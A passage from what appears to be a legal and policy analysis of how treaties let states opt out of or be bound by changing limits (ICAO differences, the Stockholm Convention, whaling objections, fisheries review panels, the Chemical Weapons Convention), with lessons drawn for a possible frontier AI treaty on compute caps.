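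The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) defends the label with figures. It estimates that CORSIA would have required airlines to offset about 5 million tonnes of emissions on these flights in 2024. The EU market dealt with more than half of the 49.1 million tonnes that flights within its scope emitted in 2022. The claim looks sound, but no one at ICAO had to agree with it. The EU put another of its four differences in category C because EU rules exempt some flights that CORSIA covers, such as research flights and subsidised regional services. Even a careful filer has plenty of room to decide what counts as a difference. The Commission had proposed a much longer list, and the final decision left out items such as a reporting deadline one month earlier than CORSIA's.

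The EU is considering extending its carbon market to flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres, which would bring in many more foreign routes, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). ICAO objected in July 2026 that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions (text in ATC News, *ICAO statement on proposed expanded scope of EU Emission Trading System*). Article 38 would allow the EU to file the stricter rule as another difference, but that would not settle the dispute. When the EU tried to charge for whole journeys to and from Europe more than a decade ago, Russia, China and the United States made it retreat, according to *The climate deal Trump won’t kill*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

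Over 55 million tonnes of American airlines' 2024 emissions were subject to CORSIA's offsetting rules, but analysts were unsure whether the airlines would take part, according to Carbon Pulse's *US airlines set for huge share of 2024 CORSIA carbon offset demand* (2026). Airlines must hand in credits for 2024 to 2026 by January 2028, but each government sets its own penalties, so American airlines could skip the credits if Washington set none. The airlines have said they are committed to the scheme, according to Fastmarkets' *US withdrawal from Paris Agreement raises questions over CORSIA credit supply*. Transport & Environment thinks the United States tolerates CORSIA because it "asks almost nothing" of it.

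A state that ignores CORSIA also escapes the usual consequence of a laxer rule. Articles 33, 39 and 40 concern the fitness of aircraft and crews, and an airline that has bought no carbon credits still has airworthy planes and licensed pilots, so other countries have no certificate to refuse. They would likewise have nothing to refuse if a country could break a limit, on frontier AI for instance, without sending anything across a border for inspection. Mayer and Ding (2023), in *Climate change mitigation in the aviation sector*, list uncertain compliance among the scheme's main weaknesses and blame it partly on the "ambiguous" legal status of ICAO's standards.

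### Does Article 38 hide non-compliance or hold the treaty together?

Critics of Article 38 say it lets a state look like a full member of a uniform system while doing as it likes. Defenders answer that the system would not exist without the article, and point to the treaty that the Chicago Convention replaced.

The Paris Convention of 1919 was stricter than the 1944 Chicago Convention. Its technical annexes had the same legal force as the treaty, and three-quarters of the total possible votes could change them for every member. The United States and the Soviet Union never joined, and other countries worked on rival treaties for the Americas and the Spanish-speaking world. The Chicago Convention kept majority voting on standards but let each state depart from them. By 2014 it had 191 parties, and Ratajczyk concludes that its apparent weakness contributed to its success.

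The comparison with the Paris Convention is suggestive, but that treaty also gave some states more votes than others, and the politics of the years after the First World War kept several countries apart. The Montreal Protocol reached universal membership without such an opt-out, but it was helped by a fund and a trade ban, which ICAO's founders lacked. Article 38 probably made it easier for governments to accept majority decisions about their own airspace, which mattered a great deal to them in 1944, but we can only guess how many would have stayed out without it.

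ICAO must report every filed difference to all its members, so critics who worry about concealment seem to have the wrong target. The audits found the problem in differences that governments hadn't filed. A government that reports a lower standard risks having other countries turn its aircraft away, while one that says nothing is presumed to comply until an auditor or a foreign inspector finds out. Many governments don't file because they lack the staff, but the incentive to stay silent doesn't help.

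Ratajczyk proposes keeping the right to differ but reducing the paperwork, with ICAO concentrating on the standards that matter most for safety. Article 38 covers a difference "in any particular respect", so ICAO probably could not narrow the legal duty to report differences without amending the convention. It could still tell governments which notices to get right first. In 2013 the Council suggested making differences easier for everyone to see and asked for a way to prevent "misuse" of the information. Its members evidently expected some governments to use an honest notice against the country that sent it.

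## What happens to a limit when countries may opt out of it?

A country that opts out of an aviation standard by filing a difference mostly affects its own airlines and passengers. Other treaties let countries opt out of limits on things that spread across borders, such as toxic chemicals, or that everyone shares, such as whales and fish. Experience with these treaties suggests that a country's opt-out does little damage when the harm stays within that country, or when other countries can keep the harm out. It can defeat the limit when one country alone can cause most of the harm.

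### Additions to a list of banned chemicals

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts toxic chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in people and animals. It began with 12 chemicals, and since 2009 its parties have added others every few years.

The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies the parties of each addition. A year later the addition binds every party that has not sent a notice of non-acceptance, and a party can withdraw its notice at any time (the International Environmental Agreements Database Project reproduces the rules). This resembles the IMO's tacit acceptance, except that no number of refusals can prevent the addition from binding the other parties.

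When it joins, a party can also declare that no addition will bind it until it ratifies that addition, so that its silence counts as a refusal. Eighteen of the 186 parties have such a declaration in force, including Australia, Canada, China, India, Russia and South Korea, according to the United Nations' depositary record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*.

When Bélanger and Morin counted acceptances of 20 additions to the Stockholm Convention, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11. China accepted six more in March 2023. Three new additions took effect in February 2025, according to the convention's secretariat. Counted the same way, Australia has now accepted none of 23 additions, India eight and China 17. The count includes one chemical twice because the parties listed it first for deliberate production and later for accidental releases. In 2025 the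 parties agreed further changes, which take effect in October and December 2026.

These gaps matter because the chemicals cross borders and China and India have large chemical industries. But a country can restrict a chemical at home without accepting its listing, so these countries probably make and use less of these chemicals than the count suggests. The declarations may also have made it easier for some of the 18 to join, and all of them still have to control the original 12 chemicals.

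The other 168 parties seldom refuse an addition, and their refusals have usually been temporary. Nine parties, counting the European Union as one, have sent a notice of non-acceptance, and they have withdrawn every notice sent before 2023. The EU's first refusal is typical. In 2013 the parties listed a flame retardant, HBCDD, that EU law still allowed. Two days before the change took effect in November 2014, the EU gave notice that it could not accept the listing until August 2015. Its own legislation then ran late, so it extended the refusal and withdrew it in April 2016, 17 months after the listing took effect.

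The opt-out notices sent since 2023 may last longer. The EU, Britain, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and Ethiopia refused the listing of UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, and none had withdrawn its refusal by March 2026.

### Does it matter whether a country must opt in or opt out?

Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that it makes a large difference whether a government has to write a letter to accept a limit or to refuse one. Her *Treaty Options* (2013) studied reservations and other clauses that let states vary how far they commit to a treaty. She found that the way a treaty frames the choice matters "powerfully", and that the pattern fits behavioural economics better than the usual assumption that states calculate their interests. People tend to stay with a default, and governments seem to do the same. The law blog Opinio Juris (2015) describes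 her evidence as quantitative and drawn from human rights treaties.

The Stockholm Convention allows a rough comparison of the two defaults because it applies both to the same chemicals. Only Britain refused methoxychlor, an old pesticide added in 2023, among the 168 parties that are bound unless they refuse. None of the 18 parties that are bound only if they accept had done so by March 2026. The difference between the groups is smaller but still large for UV-328. Six of the 168 refused it, or 32 if the EU's notice also covers its member states, and again none of the 18 had accepted.

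Selection must explain part of this, because the 18 governments chose their default. A government has good reason to make the declaration if it expects to dislike additions or if its constitution requires parliament to approve each one. Some of the 18 clearly accept some additions and not others. India accepted five of the nine additions of 2009, and Canada accepted two of the three from 2015. Selection also affects comparisons between treaties, because negotiators probably use opt-in clauses where they expect the most resistance. Low take-up may therefore reflect an unpopular obligation more than the wording of the clause.

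Inertia seems to matter too, judging by the dates. South Korea was evidently willing, since it accepted every addition up to 2022, but it did so between three and 33 months after each had taken effect for other parties. Bangladesh accepted ten years of additions on a single day in November 2022, and Argentina accepted four sets on one day two months later. This looks more like delays in paperwork than objections to the chemicals, as with the early amendments to the shipping safety convention that stalled under explicit acceptance.

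So a limit will probably cover more countries if they have to act to escape it, even when they are all equally free to do so. It is less certain how far this applies to other subjects. Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, called Galbraith's article compulsory reading for climate negotiators but doubted that all its findings applied to them. A government with a lot at stake is unlikely to miss the deadline for opting out.

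### Whaling under objection

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a new limit takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments of it. If a government objects within that time, the others get more time to object, and the limit then binds only the governments that have not objected.

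Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union used their objections to keep whaling. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists each country's catch up to 2022, and the rows add up as follows.

| Country | Legal basis | Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | 1986–87 and 1993–2022 | 16,127 |
| Soviet Union | Objection | 1985–87 | 6,056 |
| Japan | Objection | 1985–87 | 5,519 |
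| Iceland | Reservation made when it rejoined | 2006–22 | 1,454 |
| Japan | Permits for scientific research | 1987–2019 | about 17,600 |

At first the objections left the ban with almost no effect in the Antarctic. Japan and the Soviet Union took 4,969 minke whales there in each of the first two seasons, although the limit was zero. Both then stopped whaling under objection, but Japan continued under a part of the convention that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. It took more than three times as many whales under those permits as it had under objection. Closing an opt-out may push a determined government towards another way round the limit.

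The ban still prevented the extinction of several species of great whale and let some populations recover, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against all commercial whaling. By the group's figures, Norway's whalers took an average of 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban and 581 in 2022. Norway sets its own quota, now more than 1,000 a year, but its whalers have recently caught less than half of it (IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition*). That suggests weak demand for whale meat limits the catch more than any rule does.

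There is also some evidence that opt-outs keep reluctant states in a treaty. Norway has stayed in the commission since the 1982 vote. Iceland, which had no objection to rely on, left in 1992 and came back only with a reservation exempting it from the ban. Japan, no longer whaling under its objection, left in 2019 and now hunts commercially as a non-member. It had taken 1,136 whales by the end of 2022. But keeping a state in may achieve little if the limit does not bind it. Norway has reported its catches to the commission, but since 2023 it has not required its whaling vessels to carry the device that used to monitor the hunt.

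### A country that sets its own fishing quota

An objection does more direct damage in a fishery, because the members are dividing a fixed total. Scientists estimate how much the stock can lose in a year, the members agree on a total allowable catch, and each gets a share. Every tonne an objector takes above its share either comes out of the others' catch or depletes the stock.

In 2026 Russia set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes in the North-East Atlantic, which was 22.5% of the total allowable catch and nearly five times its 2004 quota. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission responded in June by limiting Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. Russia objected, but the measures took effect on 28 August, according to Baird Maritime's *New measures in place to curb Russian mackerel fishing in North-East Atlantic* (2026).

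The other members can't make the limit binding on Russia, so they have barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian ships that fish beyond the 1,495 tonnes, or taking fish from them at sea, according to the trade site FiskerForum. This works like port inspections of ships whose governments have rejected a safety rule, but it is weaker. Merchant ships have to call at foreign ports to do business, while a fishing fleet with its own tankers and a home market may be able to manage without outside help. It is too early to tell whether the measures have reduced Russia's catch.

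### An objection that a panel can review

The South Pacific has a stricter rule, written while its main stock, jack mackerel, was collapsing. Catches peaked at five million tonnes in 1995, and by the end of 2010 the stock was down to 11% of its estimated unfished size. Governments adopted a new fisheries treaty in November 2009. Before it entered into force, they agreed voluntary cuts, including one that would reduce 2011 catches to 60% of the 2010 level. Four delegations would not accept that figure, and China offered a smaller cut.

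Article 17 of the South Pacific fisheries treaty, which entered into force in 2012, allows any member to object to a decision of the treaty's commission within 60 days. The decision then doesn't bind that member to the extent of the objection, but the member must do three things at the same time as it objects.

- It must explain its grounds in detail. It may argue only that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, or that the decision conflicts with the treaty or the international law of the sea.
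- It must adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" and starts on the same date.
- It must tell the commission's secretariat what that measure is.

A review panel then examines both the complaint and the alternative. It usually has three members, one picked by the objector, one by the commission's chair, and one agreed on by both sides. The objector pays part of the cost. A country cannot object merely because the limit is inconvenient, as it can under the whaling convention, and it must offer something in the limit's place.

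Russia tested the rule within months. At its first meeting, in early 2013, the commission set a total catch of 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to each member's catch in 2010. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from one vessel, the Lafayette. French inspectors who boarded the ship in Tahiti had found no fishing gear and later described it as a converted oil tanker that processed fish. Peru's records showed that its own boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the Lafayette in 2010, so including Russia's figure would have counted much of that fish twice. The commission left the figure out, and Russia's share was zero.

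Russia objected on 19 April 2013, claiming discrimination. It set itself an alternative quota of 19,944 tonnes, the 5.54% share it would have had if the commission had accepted its figure, and promised to stop fishing once the combined catch of all fleets reached 360,000 tonnes. Chile, the European Union and New Zealand argued against Russia's position. New Zealand said that no catch for Russia could be equivalent to the decision, because any tonne Russia took would change either the total or another member's share.

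The panel reported its findings on 5 July, 77 days after the objection, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). It agreed that a share of zero was unjustifiable discrimination, because Russia had a long history in the fishery and had taken part in all the negotiations, and no one had convincingly explained why other members should gain its share. But the panel also found that Russia's quota of 19,944 tonnes was not equivalent to the decision, because other fleets had planned their season around their own shares. It recommended instead that Russia be allowed to fish only if reported catches showed that the total would probably not reach 360,000 tonnes, and only until the total reached that limit.

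So Russia won its complaint but could take only what the others left. *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, a legal article on the case, is positive overall but describes a dilemma. If a panel reads "equivalent" strictly, the replacement may be just as unacceptable to the objector as the original, but a loose reading turns the objection into an ordinary opt-out.

Ten years later, a second Russian case ended closer to the midpoint between the two sides. In February 2023 the commission adopted new shares by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against. Russia objected to its share of 32,649 tonnes and set itself 35,452. China also objected but withdrew before the hearing. The panel found no fault with the method of sharing, but ruled that the commission's procedure had discriminated against Russia. Members had spent only five days negotiating shares meant to last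 ten years, and had paid too little attention to proposals from countries in Russia's position. The panel allowed Russia at most 33,974 tonnes, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), and confirmed that the total catch limit still bound Russia.

That left Russia 1,325 tonnes above the share the commission had given it, or little more than 0.1 per cent of the total for the whole stock. The North-East Atlantic members, by contrast, were trying to limit a much larger Russian quota with no panel to appeal to. The jack mackerel stock has recovered, and the 2023 limit for the treaty's area was 981,833 tonnes, up from 360,000 in 2013. The recovery can't be credited to the review rule, since nobody knows what members would have done under a plain right to object. But the rule did protect the total both times, and within a single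 fishing season.

Russia made this easier by accepting the total each time and disputing only its own share. The case would be harder if a member rejected the total itself. That member would have to show that the limit broke the law or discriminated against it, and any alternative would have to protect the stock equally well, so the panel would probably have to decide a scientific dispute.

### When an opt-out is cheap and when it defeats the limit

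Suppose ten countries of equal size each have 100 pesticide poisonings a year, nearly all among their own farm workers, and a stricter limit would cut this to 20. If all ten accept the limit, the total falls from 1,000 to 200. If one opts out, the total falls to 280, and all 80 extra poisonings happen in that country, so the other nine are no worse off. If it exports its crops, the others can test them at the border and turn them away. The opt-out may therefore be worth offering if it persuades the tenth country to join and accept the treaty's other limits.

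Now suppose the ten countries share a fish stock that can support a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year, and each has a limit of 10,000. One opts out and takes 50,000. The total rises to 140,000 and the stock shrinks for everyone. To bring the total back to 100,000, the other nine would have to cut their combined catch from 90,000 to 50,000. Few governments would ask that of their fishermen for the benefit of the country that opted out, and each would have a reason to opt out too.

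Many real limits fall between these two. Chemicals covered by the Stockholm Convention do the most harm to people who live near the factories, but they also travel long distances. The damage to whales depends on which countries object. Norway's hunt affects mainly one species in one part of the ocean, while Japan and the Soviet Union together could keep up a large hunt in the Antarctic.

Opting out does the most damage when any one country can cause the harm on its own. Suppose each of ten countries has a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, and an escape from any of them would start a pandemic. A safety limit holds the chance of an escape to 0.1% a year at each laboratory, or about 1% for all ten. One country opts out and takes over the risky experiments that the others have given up, which raises the chance of an escape from its laboratory to 5%. The combined risk is now almost 6%.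 Even if the other nine closed their laboratories, they would still face a 5% risk each year, and they could not reliably keep the virus out at the border.

A review panel would help less with laboratories than it does with fishing. If an objector catches too much fish one year, the members can lower the total the next, but a panel that needed 77 days to rule on a laboratory might rule after the escape. The panel would have to judge the objector's alternative safeguards before the work began, and the original limit would have to bind in the meantime. Under the South Pacific rule, an objection suspends the limit before the panel reviews the objection. A frontier AI limit meant to prevent a catastrophe that crosses borders would be much closer to the laboratory case than to the pesticide one.

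## Does agreeing to a procedure count as agreeing to the limits it produces?

When one country alone can cause the harm, drafters have good reason to make a limit bind dissenters. Governments then object on grounds of sovereignty that their parliament approved the original treaty, and a meeting of foreign delegations has since changed what it requires. The usual reply is that the state agreed to this when it ratified the procedure, and that it can leave the treaty if it dislikes the result.

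The reply is legally sound, because the Vienna Convention lets states provide for majority decisions in a treaty. Whether the reply persuades a government depends on how much that government could foresee when it joined and what it would lose by leaving.

### Consent in advance

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a member state that has not "ratified, acceded to, or otherwise affirmatively accepted" it. By this test, a Montreal Protocol adjustment is nonconsensual, and so is an IMO amendment that binds a government that stayed silent. Certain amendments to International Monetary Fund rules bind every member once three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, approve them. The United States can accept this kind of majority rule without being outvoted because it holds more than 15% of the votes.

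Laurence Helfer, an American law professor, considers the reply that states consent in advance. He quotes Oona Hathaway, another American law professor, who was explaining the argument without necessarily endorsing it. In her account, a state that joins such a treaty accepts a process that it "must realize will lead to an evolution in its legal obligations". Helfer answers that most treaties are not so openly designed to evolve. He also argues that a state differs from a citizen who has accepted a constitution, because no police force can make the state obey. A government can break a new rule it finds too burdensome, and Helfer thinks it is more likely to do so if it never accepted the rule.

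The German jurist Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer cites, goes further and calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction", which seems too strong. People who join a club often agree to pay whatever fee its committee sets, and few would say they never consented to it. But Helfer's point is about what governments do afterwards, so it holds even if the consent was real. Binding every member prevents states from staying outside a rule, but it may worsen noncompliance.

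Governments have been wary. The UN Secretariat once suggested that some treaties could bind every state that neither voted against them nor opted out. States objected loudly, even though they could have opted out by letter, according to a 1980s UN review of treaty-making that Helfer cites.

### When leaving costs too much

The other half of the reply is the right to withdraw, which Helfer thinks is often worth little in practice. A state that leaves gives up the treaty's other benefits, may anger more powerful countries, and damages its reputation for keeping its word. He finds it hard to imagine a country leaving the World Trade Organization over one unfavourable ruling. Leaving also does not cancel breaches a state committed as a member. He concludes that a government determined to avoid an unwelcome rule will usually break it rather than renegotiate it or leave the treaty.

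In the early 1990s, for example, the countries of the former Soviet Union could not cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals as fast as the Montreal Protocol required. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Helfer quotes, argued that leaving the treaty would have made them even worse off, and the other parties would not renegotiate. Non-compliance may therefore have looked attractive, especially because the treaty did not specify a penalty.

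The Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders helped to bring every country in, but it also weakens the claim that countries stay by choice. The same would be true of a frontier AI treaty that cut non-members off from advanced chips. Even if leaving would do a state serious harm, its consent still counts if it knew this when it joined. The state has a stronger complaint if leaving has become more harmful since then, for instance because it has spent twenty years building its industry around membership.

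### When nobody foresaw the limit

A government that ratifies a procedure comes closer to approving its results if the treaty fixes the range of possible results. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, for example, covers only chemicals that the parties have already agreed to control. The worst a party can face is an early ban on a known product, and it can ask its industry what that ban would cost before it ratifies.

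A cap on the computation used to train AI models has a lowest possible value too, but the harm a state would suffer at that value is much harder to predict. Suppose a state agrees to a cap that its developers would reach only in several years, and a majority can lower the cap by any amount. If AI has become essential to the country's economy and armed forces by the time the majority acts, the government will have risked far more than it could have known when it agreed. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting the size and frequency of changes. If the parties could lower the cap only once a year, and by no more than half each time, a cap of 100 units could not fall below 25 within two years. A state could then plan for the worst case, or leave the treaty before it happened.

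The UN Security Council has imposed obligations that few governments could have expected when they joined the UN in 1945. Every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions on threats to peace, and for decades the Council used this power only in particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all members to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It took the main provisions from a treaty that only four states had ratified, so it bound all the other members to obligations their parliaments had not approved.

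Helfer thinks imposed rules can work when each state gains from complying as long as the others comply too, which he argues is true of denying terrorists a safe haven. With pollution, each state gains by leaving the cuts to the others, so an imposed rule must be backed by money or trade pressure. Governments would probably disagree about which case frontier AI resembles. A government that fears a catastrophe would see a shared interest in restraint, while one that hopes to win a race would see an advantage in letting its rivals slow down alone.

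### How environmental treaties keep some consent

*COPing with Consent* (2002), by the Toronto law professor Jutta Brunnée, is about how environmental treaties handle this problem. In passages that Helfer quotes, she calls ordinary treaty-making "too sluggish to produce timely responses" to environmental decline, and says the parties' regular conferences have come to resemble legislatures for a single subject.

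Apart from the Montreal Protocol, Brunnée found only a handful of treaties that let a conference change an equally important annex without allowing opt-outs, and those treaties require consensus for such a change. Each government therefore still consents, but in the meeting room instead of through later ratification. This meets an objection based on the rights of states, but not one based on the rights of parliaments, because the diplomat who could have blocked the change answers to ministers, not to parliament.

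In Helfer's view, environmental treaties had used nonconsensual procedures only when the parties largely agreed on the need to act, and the procedures were untested on questions that deeply divided states. The 2025 dispute over shipping rules raised such a question, and opponents stopped the rules before the acceptance procedure could begin.

### What a state keeps by refusing

A government can refuse to accept majority decisions and still lose control over the subject. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) describes a common view that international law must move towards majority voting because requiring consent obstructs global public goods, which no country can be excluded from, such as a stable climate. Krisch has some sympathy with this view but calls it one-sided because it leaves out the question of who should decide what.

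Krisch also doubts that states are moving towards majority voting. He finds more evidence that powerful states act alone or in small groups outside formal treaties. In competition law, one of his cases, governments failed to agree on worldwide rules at the World Trade Organization, while American courts have since 1945 applied US law to foreign agreements that were intended to affect the American market and did. The European Union has developed similar powers. A foreign company can therefore face a large fine under rules that its own government never accepted.

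Similarly, the United States restricts China's purchases of the most advanced AI chips without China's agreement. A country without much market power might still have more influence under a treaty that can outvote it than it has over rules made in Washington or Brussels. This argument is weaker for the United States and China, which are better placed to impose their own rules.

### Can the United States accept limits that the Senate has not seen?

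Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, and Congress makes federal law. A procedure that changes a treaty without a new Senate vote might therefore amend it without the consent the Constitution requires, and might hand Congress's lawmaking power to a foreign body.

Both problems arose in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the main American ruling on decisions made under the Montreal Protocol. For 2005 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production, and the rest was to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that countries should permit new production only if stocks could not meet the need and every feasible step had been taken to reduce use.

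The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised all 7,659 tonnes. It refused to publish the size of the national stockpile, which, based on the record, appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005, and it let growers without a critical use draw on it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

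The court ruled against NRDC. It held that the parties' decisions were not law within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, which puts the Protocol into American law, and were "not enforceable in federal court". The EPA's rule would therefore have been legal even if it contradicted them.

The judges noted that the Protocol provides for the parties to agree on critical uses but sets no conditions for those uses. They called this an "agreement to agree", and found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that later agreements would bind American courts. They also considered that the parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule, and had neither criticised it nor begun non-compliance proceedings against the United States.

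According to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the court's constitutional point attracted the most attention. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They imagined a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France whose members later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and wrote that nobody would think this changed American law.

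The judges avoided deciding whether such a delegation was unconstitutional by choosing a reading of the statute that did not raise the question. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". The court did not free the United States from the parties' decisions, which it described as political commitments that other countries could press in negotiations. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court similarly treated a judgment of the International Court of Justice as binding on the United States internationally, but not automatically as law that American courts had to apply.

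### Does the ruling reach adjustments?

The holding does not cover adjustments. Both sides agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, and the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol includes "adjustments adopted by the Parties". Congress had therefore given adjustments a legal status that it had not given to other decisions. The D.C. Circuit also described the 1997 adjustment, which set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, without suggesting any problem with it.

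The constitutional reasoning is harder to confine to exemptions, because an adjustment changes the text of the Protocol and neither the president nor the Senate approves the new text. If it is a problem for a foreign meeting to set the conditions of an exemption, it should be at least as much of a problem for one to set the ban itself.

The Senate consented to the Montreal Protocol in 1988 with the adjustment procedure already in it, so it arguably agreed in advance to the limits that procedure would produce. Congress has also kept some control over how adjustments reach American companies. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". The 1997 adjustment was already in force by then, so Congress could read the schedule it was approving, and a later adjustment would not have changed the EPA's instructions.

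For other chemicals, Congress went further. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to tighten its own schedule, after public comment, if the parties speed up the Protocol's schedule. A future meeting can therefore trigger an American rule that Congress has not seen. This arrangement would probably survive a court challenge, because it covers a narrow class of products and an American agency issues the rule. But no court seems to have ruled on this, and judges might be less willing to accept such an arrangement for an industry as large as AI.

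If the United States joined a frontier AI treaty whose members could lower a limit by vote, a lower limit might bind the country internationally before it bound any American company. The government would be in breach if it then failed to pass a law or issue a rule enforcing it. Congress could reduce this gap by instructing an agency in advance to apply new limits, but it would give up some of its say over them.

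### How China approves treaty changes

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratifies important treaties, including any that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council, the cabinet, approves many others. A change to a treaty follows the same route as the treaty itself.

This can be slow where a change needs China's express acceptance, as under the Stockholm Convention. The Standing Committee approved six additions to that treaty's list in December 2022, and China deposited its acceptance in March 2023. By then, the last of the six had been in effect for most parties for more than four years.

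China has nevertheless joined treaties that work faster. It is bound by adjustments to the Montreal Protocol without ratifying them, and its silence counts as acceptance of changes to the shipping safety convention. Its insistence on express acceptance therefore seems to depend more on the subject than on principle. The Standing Committee rarely obstructs the government, so needing its approval is probably less of an obstacle than needing 67 votes in the US Senate.

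### Unequal powers guard their consent

The survey of 691 environmental agreements described earlier found that treaties between unequal powers are less likely to have an amendment procedure. It scored each treaty on how unevenly economic power, measured by GDP, was spread among the parties. The median score was 0.30 for treaties without a procedure and 0.23 for those with one.

When unequal parties do include a procedure, it tends to protect each state's consent. Among treaties that require every party to accept a change before it takes effect, the most unequal quarter had inequality scores above 0.51. The comparable figure for the other types of procedure was no higher than 0.30. The United States and Russia were both more likely than most countries to belong to treaties that require every party's acceptance, and less likely to belong to treaties that let a majority bind everyone. The survey's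 explanation is that a powerful state already gets much of what it wants by bargaining, so it has little reason to accept rules that others can change without its consent.

These are correlations, and treaty size explains part of them. The strict treaties had a median of eight parties, compared with 38 for treaties that let a majority adopt a change and dissenters opt out. China belonged more often to the looser treaties, partly because it has signed fewer environmental agreements than most of the countries compared, and those it has signed tend to be large.

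The finding can have different implications for frontier AI, depending on who joins the treaty. A treaty between the United States and China alone would have two parties of roughly similar weight, and each would presumably insist on a veto. A treaty with a hundred members would be far more unequal, and the two largest AI powers would have the most to lose from a majority vote. A few powerful states do accept majority decisions without an opt-out. According to the survey, they may be able to do so safely because the other members fear their departure, so the right to leave protects a large state much better than a small one.

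### The chemical weapons precedent

States have accepted a quick procedure of this kind in a security treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties, lists chemicals in three schedules that determine what a country must declare and what inspectors may check. One negative vote at the amendment conference defeats an ordinary amendment, but Article XV also has a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes. The parties must use it for every change to the schedules.

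The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that runs the treaty, has 60 days to evaluate a party's proposal. The agency's Executive Council of 41 member states then makes a recommendation. If the Council supports the proposal and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved and normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the agency notifies them.

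A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, which tries to reach consensus. If that fails, the chair must delay any vote for 24 hours while talks continue, and a two-thirds majority can then adopt the change. No party can opt out of the change, but a party can leave the treaty by giving only 90 days' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It could therefore leave before the change took effect, which a country that lost a vote under the Montreal Protocol normally could not do.

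The parties changed the lists for the first time in 2019. The year before, attackers in Salisbury, England, had used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the strictest schedule, and the Council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which had made a rival proposal, objected within the 90 days. Negotiators revised both proposals, and the conference adopted them together by consensus in November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

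So the procedure worked between rivals during a serious dispute, though Russia's objection forced the others to negotiate, and in practice the parties still relied on consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, but that is as hard to prove here as it is for the Montreal Protocol.

Governments had less at stake than it might seem, because the convention already bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. Listing a chemical adds declarations, inspections and tight limits on production for permitted purposes such as research. A frontier AI treaty might set a numerical limit without a general ban, in which case a new limit would determine what was legal at all.

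The US Senate also arranged to follow such changes without voting on each one. When it consented to the convention in 1997, it required the president to notify its foreign relations committee of any proposed addition to the schedules, report on the likely effect on American industry, and consult the Senate on whether to object. Senators would therefore have a chance to influence any decision not to object.

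### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI rules

Neither government has publicly offered to accept a binding limit on frontier AI that others could tighten. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position would presumably rule out a limit set by majority vote, but it leaves room for an agreement between governments.

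China has been more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and it has said that the UN should play a central part in governing AI. It did not propose a ceiling on what models can do or a procedure for lowering one.

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting in Washington between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Public statements before the meeting were still far from a treaty. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before, quotes Trump's claim that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and reports his argument that regulation could let China overtake it.

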